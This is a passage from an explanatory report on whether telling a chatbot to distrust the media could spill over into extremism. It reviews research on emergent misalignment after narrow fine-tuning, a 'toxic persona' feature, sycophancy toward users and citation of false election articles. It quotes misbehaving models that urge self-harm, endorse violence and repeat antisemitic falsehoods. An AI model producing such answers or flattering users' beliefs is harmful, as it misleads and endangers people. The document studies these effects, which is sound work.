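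| Correlation | Chance of being in the top tenth on both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 12% |
| 0.12 | 14% |
| 0.30 | 22% |
| 0.39 | 26% |
| 0.90 | 69% |

In the three-nation study, the correlation between distrust of the media and conspiracy mentality was 0.12. A rough estimate of the correlation between distrust of the media and antisemitism is 0.05. At either value, a very distrustful person is only slightly more likely than anyone else to be in the top tenth for the other attitude. Even if the correlation were 0.30, nearly four in five very distrustful people would not be in that top tenth.

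Models exaggerate such correlations, and *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found that the models that follow personas most faithfully also exaggerate differences in traits far beyond those seen in people. But the exaggeration that Bang and colleagues measured in the General Social Survey would raise the correlation from 0.12 to 0.39 at most, which still leaves the chance of the second attitude at about one in four. The second attitude would be the normal result only if the model treated a loose tendency as almost a rule, as in the last row.

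The top tenth is also a broad definition of extremism. In a country where few people are antisemitic, it would include many people with fairly mild views.

### Creating a link on purpose

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents can teach a model to connect two unrelated behaviours. They invented characters with two behaviours each. One, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Another, Quanquer, is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. For each character they generated 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels, and trained a model to predict this text mixed with ordinary web pages.

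This training alone produced neither behaviour. The researchers then wrote system prompts that requested only the harmless one, such as an interest in quantum mechanics, and asked the model questions designed to reveal the other. That other behaviour appeared in 47% of answers for Quanquer, 45% for Ducky and 56% for a third character who loves owls and acacia trees. Without training on the documents, the same prompts produced it in none of the answers.

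So a system prompt can bring out a behaviour that it never mentions, without changing the model's weights further. This is the most direct support for the third link in the argument, but the experiment made the inference unusually easy. The documents about the owl-lover, for example, presented the preferences for owls and acacias as distinguishing the owl-lover from others, and stated that those who don't prefer owls don't prefer acacias either. Distrust of the media isn't exclusive to one group in this way. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether similar associations form when a model learns from a realistic mixture of text.

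A model can also learn to connect two traits through a third. In one fine-tuning experiment, some documents paired the rubber-duck manner with discouraging friendships, and others paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. Training the model on the duck manner alone made it recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document had mentioned ducks and whisky together. A model could in principle connect distrust with antisemitism in the same way, through conspiracy theories, even if few writers mention distrust and antisemitism together.

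Second, the effect was selective. The Quanquer model expressed the wish to conquer humanity in only 10% of answers when it was trained to be interested in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, and in none when it was trained to be interested in artificial intelligence. If prompts are as selective, an instruction to check every source could have quite different effects from an instruction to assume that journalists are biased.

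*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) also provides evidence from a link that nobody deliberately created. It reports that 9 of 13 models validated users' opinions more when they played more agreeable personas. But wanting to please people is almost part of what "agreeable" means, so these traits are much more closely related than media criticism and antisemitism. Most of the models also flattered users less with a persona than without one, so giving a model a persona doesn't always make it worse.

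### Changing the sources, the audience or the restraints

A careful research assistant who is forbidden to use newspapers, government agencies and universities will write a worse report on vaccines, despite being just as careful as before. Source substitution would affect a model in the same way. The model should make more false claims about vaccines or elections, but its answers about whether a leader may ignore the courts should not change. The increase in false claims should also be smaller if the developer supplies good evidence from outside the media, such as court records.

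*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives this some indirect support. It reports that a prompt can change which evidence a model selects for a claim without improving its verdict. Because evidence and verdict can change separately, tests of source choice have to examine both.

Matching the user is a form of sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Sycophancy seems to spread easily between subjects. When Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained models to give sycophantic answers to legal questions, the models became about as sycophantic on finance, security and sport (*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*). Unsafe advice spread less fully. A friendly manner can make sycophancy worse. According to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised error rates by about 7.6 percentage points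 on ordinary questions and by 11 points when users stated a belief of their own.

A system prompt comes from the developer, so this mechanism works only if the instruction acts as a clue about the audience. A chatbot whose developer tells it that the media are biased probably serves people who think so. An experimenter could test this by keeping the instruction and varying the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a similar design, giving the model a description of the right person, a description of someone as different as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and race, or no description. If the wrong description has the same effect as the right one, the model isn't adapting to the individual. To test distrust, the user could mention that they work for a newspaper. The model should then drop its hostility to journalists if it was matching its audience, but keep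 it if it had taken on a new character.

An instruction might also relax the caution a model learned in post-training, such as its habit of declining to write slurs. This would not require any new belief, because the model could already produce the unwanted answers. Marks and colleagues consider the possibility that post-training adds something like a content filter, separate from the characters the model plays. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making anthrax, outside any conversation with a user, it always changed the subject. This suggests that some restraints work even when the model is not answering as the Assistant. Restraints may also limit the damage from bad training, since OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* traces some of the protection against it to internal features of the helpful assistant.

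If weaker restraint is the cause, the model should become cruder about all sorts of groups, including ones that distrustful people don't particularly dislike, so its offensive answers shouldn't follow the pattern of human attitudes. The effect should be strongest when users provoke it. This mechanism fits an invitation to be "politically incorrect" much better than an instruction to doubt newspapers, which doesn't give the model permission to offend anyone.

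### The case against spillover

Developers train chat models to follow instructions, and most instructions have nothing to do with character. A model asked to answer in French doesn't become more favorable to France. Similarly, a model told to distrust mainstream sources can treat press reports as biased and look for corroboration without changing its other views.

Most system prompts read more like settings than like descriptions of a person. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 companies and found that operational details outweighed statements of values and rules about refusal. A line about sources would look ordinary in such a prompt. Leaked prompts may not be typical, but a comparison with prompts published by companies gave a similar result.

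The persona account itself gives another reason for doubt. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, but Marks and colleagues point out that this doesn't happen if the user in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code. Writing bad code on request is evidence of obedience rather than malice. By the same reasoning, a model that distrusts newspapers because its developer told it to reveals little about its character. The fact that it was given the instruction might still matter, because developers are more likely to give one like it to a partisan chatbot than to a homework helper, though they might also give it to a tool for checking press coverage.

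The wording of the instruction could decide which of these readings applies. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes, hoping they would also admit to hidden goals. The honesty spread less to hidden goals when a system prompt during training simply told the model to admit mistakes. A prompt that gave the model a character of "uncompromising honesty" sometimes made it spread more, though the results were mixed. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) found a related difference inside 17 models, where prompts that set a persona or a format changed the processing deeply and prompts about safety barely did. "You are a fearless truth-teller whom the media hate" would therefore be riskier than "Assume the media are biased", which is closer to a rule than to a persona.

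*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the persona account explains a lot but calls it incomplete, partly because models now reason at length before they answer. In a simple form of this reasoning, the model produces several candidate answers, compares them and chooses the best. Its character can influence which candidates it produces and which one it chooses, but the procedure itself has nothing to do with character. A reasoning model could therefore obey the instruction by adding one test to the comparison, such as whether an answer relies on a single newspaper.

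A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that the account could explain almost any outcome. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if training on such code had left models harmless, the account's supporters could have counted that as a success too. A co-author replied that the code in the training examples looks deliberately harmful, and that the account predicts only that malice will become more common, not that it will become the norm.

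That reply makes the account easier to defend but less alarming. If an instruction to distrust the media raised the share of extremist answers from 0.02% to 0.3%, as in the example with a well-trained model, the account's prediction would be correct. A company with millions of users would have good reason to worry about those answers, but more than 99% of the model's answers would still not be extremist.

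## Does narrow training make a model extremist in general?

Narrow training can make a model hostile or bigoted on subjects that the training never touched. Researchers have produced this effect by training models on faulty code, bad medical advice and even a taste for country music. But some models barely change, and the rest go wrong in different ways, only some of which are extremist. Most of these experiments change a model's weights using dozens to thousands of examples, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of a single line in Grok's system prompt.

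### From insecure code to threats

Betley and colleagues first reported in February 2025 on an experiment in which they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the trained model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

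In the control experiment, users asked for the same insecure code for a security course. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), most of the broad misalignment then disappeared, so the flaws in the code themselves can't explain the result.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models and added a control in which they trained each model on secure code. GPT-4o rated the answers to the same eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers:

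| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 89 | 84 | 54 |

The newer GPT-4.1 did worse than GPT-4o. The results for the two Qwen models are harder to interpret because their answers also became confused. The coherence of Qwen3's answers fell from 99 to 51 after fine-tuning on insecure code, and to 46 after fine-tuning on secure code, so either kind of code seems to have damaged the model.

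Domingues and colleagues tested eight smaller open models on 13 training sets, most of which contained bad advice or wrong answers on some subject. They express each change as a share of the largest possible increase in misbehavior. For example, if a model misbehaved in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards, it moved 40 points out of a possible 80, a shift of 0.5. The average shift was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B but only 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two most recent models.

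The two newest models may not have learned much from the training, so their results don't show that newer models resist the effect. One training set was designed to teach models to make things up, and another to flatter users. The shifts in these behaviours were between about zero and 0.05 for the two newest models, compared with 0.22 to almost 1 for the other six. Testing a model that hasn't learned a behaviour can't show whether that behaviour would spread. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8 learned little because their efficient fine-tuning method left too much of its unusual architecture unchanged.

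Training on insecure code also caused little misalignment in these open models. Averaged over all eight models, the rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions rounded to zero. Others have reproduced the first result in GPT-4o, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the training settings.

### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They reproduced the insecure-code result and also trained versions of the model on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Then they compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, before and after training:

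1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts and recorded the activations in a middle layer.
2. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break these activations down into features. A feature is a direction in the activations that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as sarcasm. There were 2.1 million features, and only a few are active at once.
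3. They ranked the features by how much more active they had become after the bad training, and kept the top 1,000.
4. They raised each of these features artificially in the original GPT-4o to see whether this alone caused misalignment, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.
5. They lowered the same ten features in the misaligned models to see whether their behaviour improved.

The strongest feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters in the text used to interpret it, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. When they raised it, the original GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character. When they lowered it, the misaligned models gave fewer misaligned answers. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the feature directly and the behaviour then changed. The rise in this feature also separated all the misaligned models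 in the study from all the aligned ones.

Training on bad advice might instead have removed restraints from safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning on the same bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so a loss of restraint can't be the whole explanation.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports the idea that the unwanted character exists before fine-tuning. In a small Qwen model, bad training on four unrelated subjects relied on the same few directions in the activations. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the bad training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

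The effect was easy to reverse. After Wang and colleagues had trained GPT-4o on insecure code, further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although health is unrelated to code. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds stayed above their original level. The quick recovery suggests that the bad training had suppressed the assistant character without erasing it.

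The ten features give less support to the claim about distrust. Most of them involve sarcasm, satire or fiction, and none of their descriptions mentions conspiracy theories, prejudice or suspicion of institutions. Wang and colleagues showed that models store something like a general villain, but the popular argument also needs evidence that distrust of the media activates this villain.

### Harmless facts about Hitler

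In December 2025, Betley and another group of colleagues studied a case closer to political extremism. They wrote 90 short questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner's music. Each fact was harmless and true of many other people, but a model trained on them took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

The persona was tied to a format. Domingues and colleagues bring it out by instructing the model to wrap its answer in a particular pair of start and end markers. A company that tested such a model with ordinary questions might therefore find nothing wrong.

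The same reasoning that connects a phrase with a type of writer explains why harmless facts can be so effective. If a fact is only twice as likely to be true of Hitler as of some other candidate, it doubles the odds that the speaker is Hitler rather than the other candidate. If the facts were independent, 90 of them would multiply those odds by 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷. Real biographical facts overlap, so the true figure would be far smaller, but many weak clues can still identify one person almost with certainty if they all fit.

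The Hitler experiment shows that a model can infer an extremist speaker from innocent material, but that inference took far more evidence than a line in a prompt provides. An instruction to assume media bias is a single clue that fits many people.

### Economics, country music and pseudoscience

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether training a model on respectable but slanted text about one subject shifts its views on others. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers, all in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians. Another GPT-4.1 model then scored the trained models' views on other subjects, from criminal justice to cultural taste, on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

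Training on right-leaning economics moved the average score 0.19 to the right, and training on left-leaning economics moved it 0.17 to the left. When asked questions such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, the models trained on right-wing economics also chose "right" and related directions, such as "clockwise" and "starboard", somewhat more often than before. This suggests that part of the spread comes from shallow associations between words rather than from a worldview.

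The shifts were smaller on an independent set of opinion questions. A score that started at 0.05 fell to 0.01 after right-leaning training and rose to 0.07 after left-leaning training. A smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, also moved in the expected directions but not as far.

Graham and colleagues then tried to provoke extreme answers. One set of 85 prompts concerned race science, antisemitism, white nationalism and hostility to transgender people. Another 85 concerned communist atrocities and revolutionary violence. The table gives the average extremity of the answers, where 0 means no extreme content and 1 means fully extreme:

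| Training set | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-coded taste in music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Accurate food-safety advice in a "wellness" tone | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Pseudoscientific food-safety advice | 0.63 | 0.60 |

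Training on balanced economics answers raised the score on right-wing prompts exactly as much as training on right-leaning ones did, so the right-leaning slant can't be what made that model more extreme on these prompts. Graham and colleagues point out that the balanced answers may still lean right of GPT-4.1's usual views. Alternatively, the academic tone may make a model more willing to discuss race and intelligence as an open question.

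The music training set had 100 short questions about songs and artists, and the model learned from it to prefer country music to hip-hop. When asked about Jews, the model falsely said that they make up 40% of Congress and that they have the power people accuse them of having. On the Political Compass, a political questionnaire, it scored in the right-wing authoritarian quadrant. So two of the outcomes that people fear from teaching a model distrust appeared after training that concerned neither distrust nor politics.

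But the training answers contained more than a preference for certain instruments. One recommended "real songs with real instruments" and lyrics that "aren't filthy". Graham and colleagues asked six other models to sort the music answers and other test items into left and right without seeing the intended labels, and the models' choices matched the labels 92% of the time. Models evidently recognise the cultural stereotype easily, and recognising it may have been enough for the trained model to reproduce the rest of the stereotype.

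Of the training sets, pseudoscientific food advice is the closest to an instruction to distrust mainstream sources. Its answers include complaints that scientists "fixate on specific temperatures" and claims that the official danger zone for storing food is more flexible than people are told. After training on 100 such answers, the model agreed with claims that challenged the mainstream, from both the left and the right. The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* is a forged document about a supposed Jewish plot for world domination. When a user said it was fake, the model treated the insistence on debunking it as suspicious.

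Distrust, conspiracy belief and antisemitism appeared together in this model, as the popular argument predicts. But its training answers were deliberately false, and its score on a school mathematics test fell by 16 percentage points, so we can't tell whether it learned to distrust experts or just to state falsehoods confidently. A fairer test would train a model on accurate criticism of experts or newspapers. Training on accurate advice in a wellness tone comes closer to that, although the advice didn't attack mainstream sources. This training barely raised the score on right-wing prompts, but it made the model less willing to correct users with dangerous delusions.

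Some models also showed some of these traits without the others. The model trained on right-leaning economics engaged with race science but resisted conspiracy theories. If it had learned far-right attitudes as a single package, it should have accepted both.

All these training sets except the wellness and food-safety ones are limited as evidence because they carry cultural or political signals that an instruction about sources might not. To check whether AI-written training text had caused the effect, Graham and colleagues instead used answers that think tanks had published. Training on 147 answers from conservative and libertarian organisations raised the rate of strongly extreme answers to the provocative prompts from 0.4% to 24.7%. Training on 92 answers from left-leaning organisations raised it to 5.1%. Ordinary political writing can therefore produce the effect, at least when users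 ask leading questions.

*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) used left- and right-leaning answers on six topics, including crime, immigration and science, to find the parts of a model that control its political stance. Graham and colleagues report that this work identified "general political neurons", which connect one topic with another. If a model treats distrust of the media as a political signal, as the American survey evidence would justify, that distrust could affect its opinions on unrelated political topics through these neurons, though the neurons wouldn't by themselves make it extremist.

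### Do misaligned models become hostile to particular groups?

Antisemitic quotations show that a model can produce such answers, but not how often. Domingues and colleagues measured how often models gave hostile answers about groups. They asked models whether they agreed with toxic statements about various groups, and gave them ambiguous stories that invite a stereotyped guess. In one story, nothing indicates which of two people did something wrong, so the only unbiased answer is that nobody can tell.

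The shift averaged 0.24 for toxic statements and 0.26 for stereotypes about religion across the eight models and 13 training sets. The models had produced almost no abusive content before training, so 0.24 means roughly a quarter of the coherent answers to the toxic statements became hostile. Matched controls, trained on good answers to the same questions, showed almost no change on either kind of test.

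The shift for stereotypes about religion was similar to those for race, gender identity, sexual orientation and social class, which were between 0.21 and 0.25. This looks more like a general tendency to stereotype than antisemitism in particular, although the benchmark has no separate score for stereotypes about Jews. The averages include one training set that openly taught models to be evil, and none that taught distrust.

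There is less evidence that narrow training produces authoritarian views. Besides the result for country music, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) quotes a model that recommended "absolute censorship to limit cultural and political diversity" after training on risky financial advice. One quotation can't show how common such answers are, and the same model might recommend anarchy in other answers.

### One character or several faults?

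If bad training replaced the assistant with a single villainous character, all kinds of misbehaviour should increase together. Domingues and colleagues tested this with eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery of users and help with dangerous weapons. They removed the average effect of each training set and looked for patterns in the remaining variation across models. One pattern, in which all eight behaviours rose or fell together, accounted for 77.5% of that variation. The next two patterns accounted for 9.8% and 4.1%.

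They summarise this as an effective number of dimensions, which equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

1 / (0.775² + 0.098² + 0.041² + …) ≈ 1.6

The result would be 1 if the behaviours always changed together and 8 if they varied independently. A value of 1.6 is much closer to what a single trait would produce.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the models have a single persona. Removing the average effect of each training set leaves the differences between models, which were large. Ministral changed on nearly everything, while Qwen3.8 changed on nothing. Those differences would produce a strong shared pattern even if the behaviours had separate causes, much as students who miss a whole term do badly in every subject.

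Misaligned models can misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to the original eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. Wang and colleagues found that raising the toxic persona feature inside GPT-4o led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas raising a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors.

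Costa and Vicente propose that bad training also damages a model's ability to portray any character, an effect they call persona-model collapse. They asked models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to answer a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose an extreme rating (0 or 5) for 19% of its answers before it was trained on insecure code and 73% afterwards. The trained model was also less consistent when it answered the same question ten times as the same character. Its lowest and highest ratings sometimes differed by four points or more, which never happened with the original model.

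Training on secure code also raised the share of extreme ratings, to 48%, so much of the change is a side effect of fine-tuning on code. In Qwen3's final layer, the activations for different characters varied along about 10% fewer effective directions than before training, but across all layers the difference from the secure-code control was only half a percentage point.

The content of the answers is a stronger argument against the idea that the insecure-code models simply became villains. When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play toxic characters, their ratings for care and fairness fell. Most of the insecure-code models, without any role-play, still rated care and fairness highly, along with the questionnaire's other values. The questionnaire includes the statement that all children need to learn respect for authority. A model that agrees strongly with nearly everything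 will agree with that too, so a researcher who looked only at the items about authority might mistake it for an authoritarian.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't explain the effect by treating models as human-like. According to Costa and Vicente, it found that the distance between a question and the centre of the training data in the model's activations, measured before fine-tuning, predicts harmful answers afterwards. This relationship was different when a model was prompted to be evil. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's activations on a question before training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Both results suggest that the damage depends partly on how the model already represents each question, which a switch to a single villainous persona would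 not explain.

Most likely, training on bad examples strengthens a model's general tendency towards bad behaviour, and the subject and tone of those examples determine which faults appear. This fits the popular argument less well than a hidden set of extremist beliefs would, because it makes antisemitism one possible fault among many.

### When the examples are in the prompt

Experiments that put the bad examples in the prompt are closer to Grok's case than fine-tuning is. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) kept the harmful text the same and changed only how it was presented. Presenting harmful answers as demonstrations for the model to continue raised broad misalignment by 30 percentage points for finance and 32 for sports. So a prompt can cause broad misalignment without any training, but the effect depends a lot on whether the prompt presents the text as an example of how the model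 should behave or as something to read.

Graham and colleagues found that prompts had less effect beyond the topic of the examples. They gave the original GPT-4.1 five of their training examples in a system prompt and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values "across all topics". This reproduced most of the political shift on economics. On other subjects, the right-leaning examples had little effect, and fine-tuning moved the model further than the prompt did. Insecure-code examples in the prompt caused no broad misalignment. Flaws in code may be less obvious than reckless financial advice, which could explain why the two studies disagree.

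They also tried a written description in place of examples, telling the model that it was an economist who emphasised market efficiency. This condition is the most like an ordinary system prompt. Its main effect was a strong change in the model's tone, while the model's political views changed less coherently than they did with examples.

The proportion of bad examples also matters. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in the training data, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but only once three quarters of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, a level at which the models gave no misaligned answers. A single instruction to assume bias might likewise change something inside a model without changing what it writes.

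An instruction to assume that the media are biased is not plainly bad, so it resembles the security-course request more than the original insecure code. But the training on economics and country music wasn't plainly bad either. A model might still respond to the instruction as a political signal, even if it found nothing malicious in it.

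## What happens in controlled tests when a prompt expresses distrust?

Prompts that express distrust change what language models write. Given a list of a person's conspiracy beliefs, models predict that the person holds others too, and some models cite different articles when told that the user distrusts the media. But no study found so far tells a model only to distrust mainstream sources and then scores its answers for antisemitism or authoritarianism. The tests that score those attitudes use prompts that are already political or extremist.

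### A list of conspiracy beliefs

Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, tested whether one kind of conspiracy belief brings others with it. They collected 126 statements from four psychological questionnaires, including the one by Bruder and colleagues, and sorted them into five themes:

- nothing happens by coincidence
- secret groups or governments control events
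- science and scientists can't be trusted
- someone is hiding the truth from the public
- UFOs and aliens are real

They used four open models of medium size: Gemma 3, a version of Gemma 3 without its safeguards, Qwen3 and Mistral Small. Each test had two steps:

1. The system prompt listed statements from one theme as the beliefs of a survey participant. One such belief was that some events happen differently from the way scientists claim.
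2. The model predicted how this participant would rate another statement, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

The researchers tried every pairing of a starting theme with a tested theme. Before they added any beliefs to the prompt, the models' average ratings ranged from 2.2 for UFOs to 3.8 for hidden truth. With the beliefs added, the averages rose above 4.5 in all five themes.

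To check whether the model might be producing such scores by agreeing with everything, Corso and colleagues included oddball questions and a questionnaire on open-minded thinking. The answers to both barely changed, so the prompts' effect was fairly specific to conspiracy statements.

Mistrust of science is the theme closest to distrust of the media, but Corso and colleagues report averages over all the starting themes, so their results don't show the effect of mistrust of science alone. Prompts about secret governments could account for much of the rise.

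### How surprising is a score of 4.5?

Someone who believes every statement on one theme is far from average, so a good forecaster should expect high scores on related themes too. Suppose that two themes both average 3 in the population, have the same spread and correlate at *r*. The best forecast for a person who scores 5 on the first theme is then:

3 + (5 − 3) × *r* = 3 + 2*r*

A forecast above 4.5 requires a correlation above 0.75, which is high but not absurd for questionnaires that psychologists designed to measure one general tendency.

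Distrust of the media is a much weaker predictor. In the three-nation study, its correlation with conspiracy mentality was 0.12, which gives a forecast of 3.24, or 3 if the model must answer with a whole number. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about prompts that mention media bias but no plot.

The models' agreement with the statements on open-minded thinking even rose slightly, whereas Bowes and colleagues found that more open-minded people believe fewer conspiracy theories. Corso and colleagues suggest that the models may associate a taste for alternative explanations with an open mind. Many conspiracy believers would probably call themselves open-minded, but the human studies also relied on self-descriptions and still found a negative link. The models therefore seem to have reversed this link, so an instruction to adopt one attitude can't be relied on to produce the others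 that go with it in people.

The prompt also asked how "this individual" would respond, so a model that answered 5 may simply have predicted that person's answer well. Corso and colleagues accept that adopting a supplied set of beliefs is normal instruction-following, but they worry more that the models did so without the refusals that openly racist material usually triggers.

These tests didn't include racist or antisemitic statements, so this contrast depends on other research. If the contrast is right, it partly weakens the popular argument, because a model given a prompt that expresses distrust could endorse conspiracy theories and still refuse to make antisemitic statements.

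Another part of the study shows how these models connect distrust with party politics. The researchers gave the models profiles of survey participants and asked them to explain their predictions. The explanations often mentioned distrust and government narratives for Republicans, but more often mentioned education and critical thinking for Democrats. The models also predicted more conspiracy belief for Republicans.

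### A note about a user who distrusts the media

Hagar's experiment tested distrust of the media more directly. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Each model answered every question ten times in each of ten conditions, for a total of 3,000 answers. One condition included no note about the user, and each of the other nine included a different one.

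The ten fixed search results for each question were three articles from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist publishers, three from right-leaning publishers and one with a false claim or conspiracy theory.

Hagar measured political balance from the first three articles each answer cited. The score is the number of right-leaning articles minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the number of articles counted, so it runs from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning). Without a note, all six models leaned left, with average scores between −0.10 and −0.36.

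The distrust note moved the average score 0.12 points to the right, about as far as a note that the user was a Republican. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes an answer's score by two thirds of a point, so the shift equals one such replacement in every five or six answers.

The results differed a lot between models:

| Model | Shift in balance | False article cited, no note | False article cited, distrust note |
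|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.17 | 24% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.08 | 6% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.07 | 26% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.14 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.19 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.22 | 0% | 0% |

Citations of false articles rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points, but that average doesn't describe any of these models well. Only Opus 5.5 had a statistically significant increase of its own. Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, cited the false articles slightly less often with the note than without it.

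OpenAI's Sol and Astra moved further to the right than any Claude model but never cited a false article. The search results included right-leaning publishers such as Fox News and *The Daily Wire*, so these models could accommodate the user without using the conspiracy material. Sol's average still leaned left with the note in place.

Part of the difference between the companies comes from how many sources their models cite. Without a note, the Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles and the OpenAI models about three. If they had chosen at random, the false article would have appeared in about 70% of the Claude answers and 30% of the OpenAI ones. Even Opus, which cited it in 54% of answers, was probably avoiding it to some extent. The false article rarely appeared among the first three citations, and the note raised its frequency there by only 0.7 percentage points.

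The three OpenAI models cited no false articles when given the distrust note, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the note has no effect. Each model gave 50 answers with the note, or 150 in total. If the models cited a false article in 2% of such answers, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 150.

Hagar also used a second statistical model to analyse the citations. The estimated average increase across all six language models was only 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to 4.6. That estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the OpenAI models, which never cited the articles. For the Claude models alone, the estimate was 6.5 points, but the interval again included zero.

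The effect also varied by question. Hagar repeated the main analysis five times, leaving out a different question each time, and the average increase ranged from 4.6 to 9.2 points. These averages imply that the note raised citation of the false article by about 13 points on one question and lowered it by about 5 on another. The average rose whichever question was left out, but five questions are too few to say how the note would affect election questions in general.

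### Why did the citations change?

One possible reason is the note's second sentence, which mentions the user's theory of problems with the election's integrity. The false articles fit such a theory well, with claims of organised voting by noncitizens, fabricated mail ballots in Nevada, falsified polls and a possible staged attack before the vote. A helpful assistant might cite the articles as relevant to the user's project, even if only to correct them.

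The models could also have been matching the user's tastes. Other notes, which said that the user liked to read a particular publisher, had a far larger effect than the distrust note. They raised the publisher's chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. One would expect this from models that cater to their users, and it requires no change in a model's own opinions.

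Agência FAPESP reports similar behaviour in a Brazilian test of 21 models, including versions of GPT, Grok, Llama and Gemini. The researchers told the models that the user was on the left, told them the user was on the right, or gave them no political information. All 21 adjusted their answers to the user's side, though to different degrees.

A third possibility is that the models took distrust of the media as a sign that the user was a Republican. The nearly identical shifts in political balance fit this explanation, as does American survey evidence linking accusations of slanted news to the right. But the Republican note produced no detectable increase in citations of false articles, so party identity can't easily explain that part of the result. Either source substitution or the sentence about election integrity can explain it.

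Hagar used notes about the user's occupation to test whether models infer a user's party from a correlated trait. In the United States, college professors are among the most Democratic occupations and real estate brokers among the most Republican. If the models had inferred a party from the job, the professor note should have moved citations left and the broker note should have moved them right.

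The professor note moved the balance by −0.04 and the broker note by −0.03, and neither change was statistically significant. The professor result could still reflect a weak inference about the user's politics, since openly calling the user a Democrat also moved the balance by only about −0.04. The broker result is harder to explain that way, because the Republican note moved citations clearly to the right and the broker note did not.

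The occupation results are limited evidence against the idea that a model's output automatically reflects everything that correlates with its prompt. Hagar treated them as exploratory and tested only two jobs. An occupation is also a less direct political clue than an opinion about the media.

The houseplant note, a placebo, had no detectable effect on average, but it moved Opus 5.5 to the right by 0.13, compared with 0.17 for the distrust note. That may be chance, because Hagar made many such comparisons, but distrust may not explain all of Opus's political shift. The same doubt doesn't apply to false articles, because the placebo left the average rate of citing them unchanged.

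### Political roles and conspiracy belief

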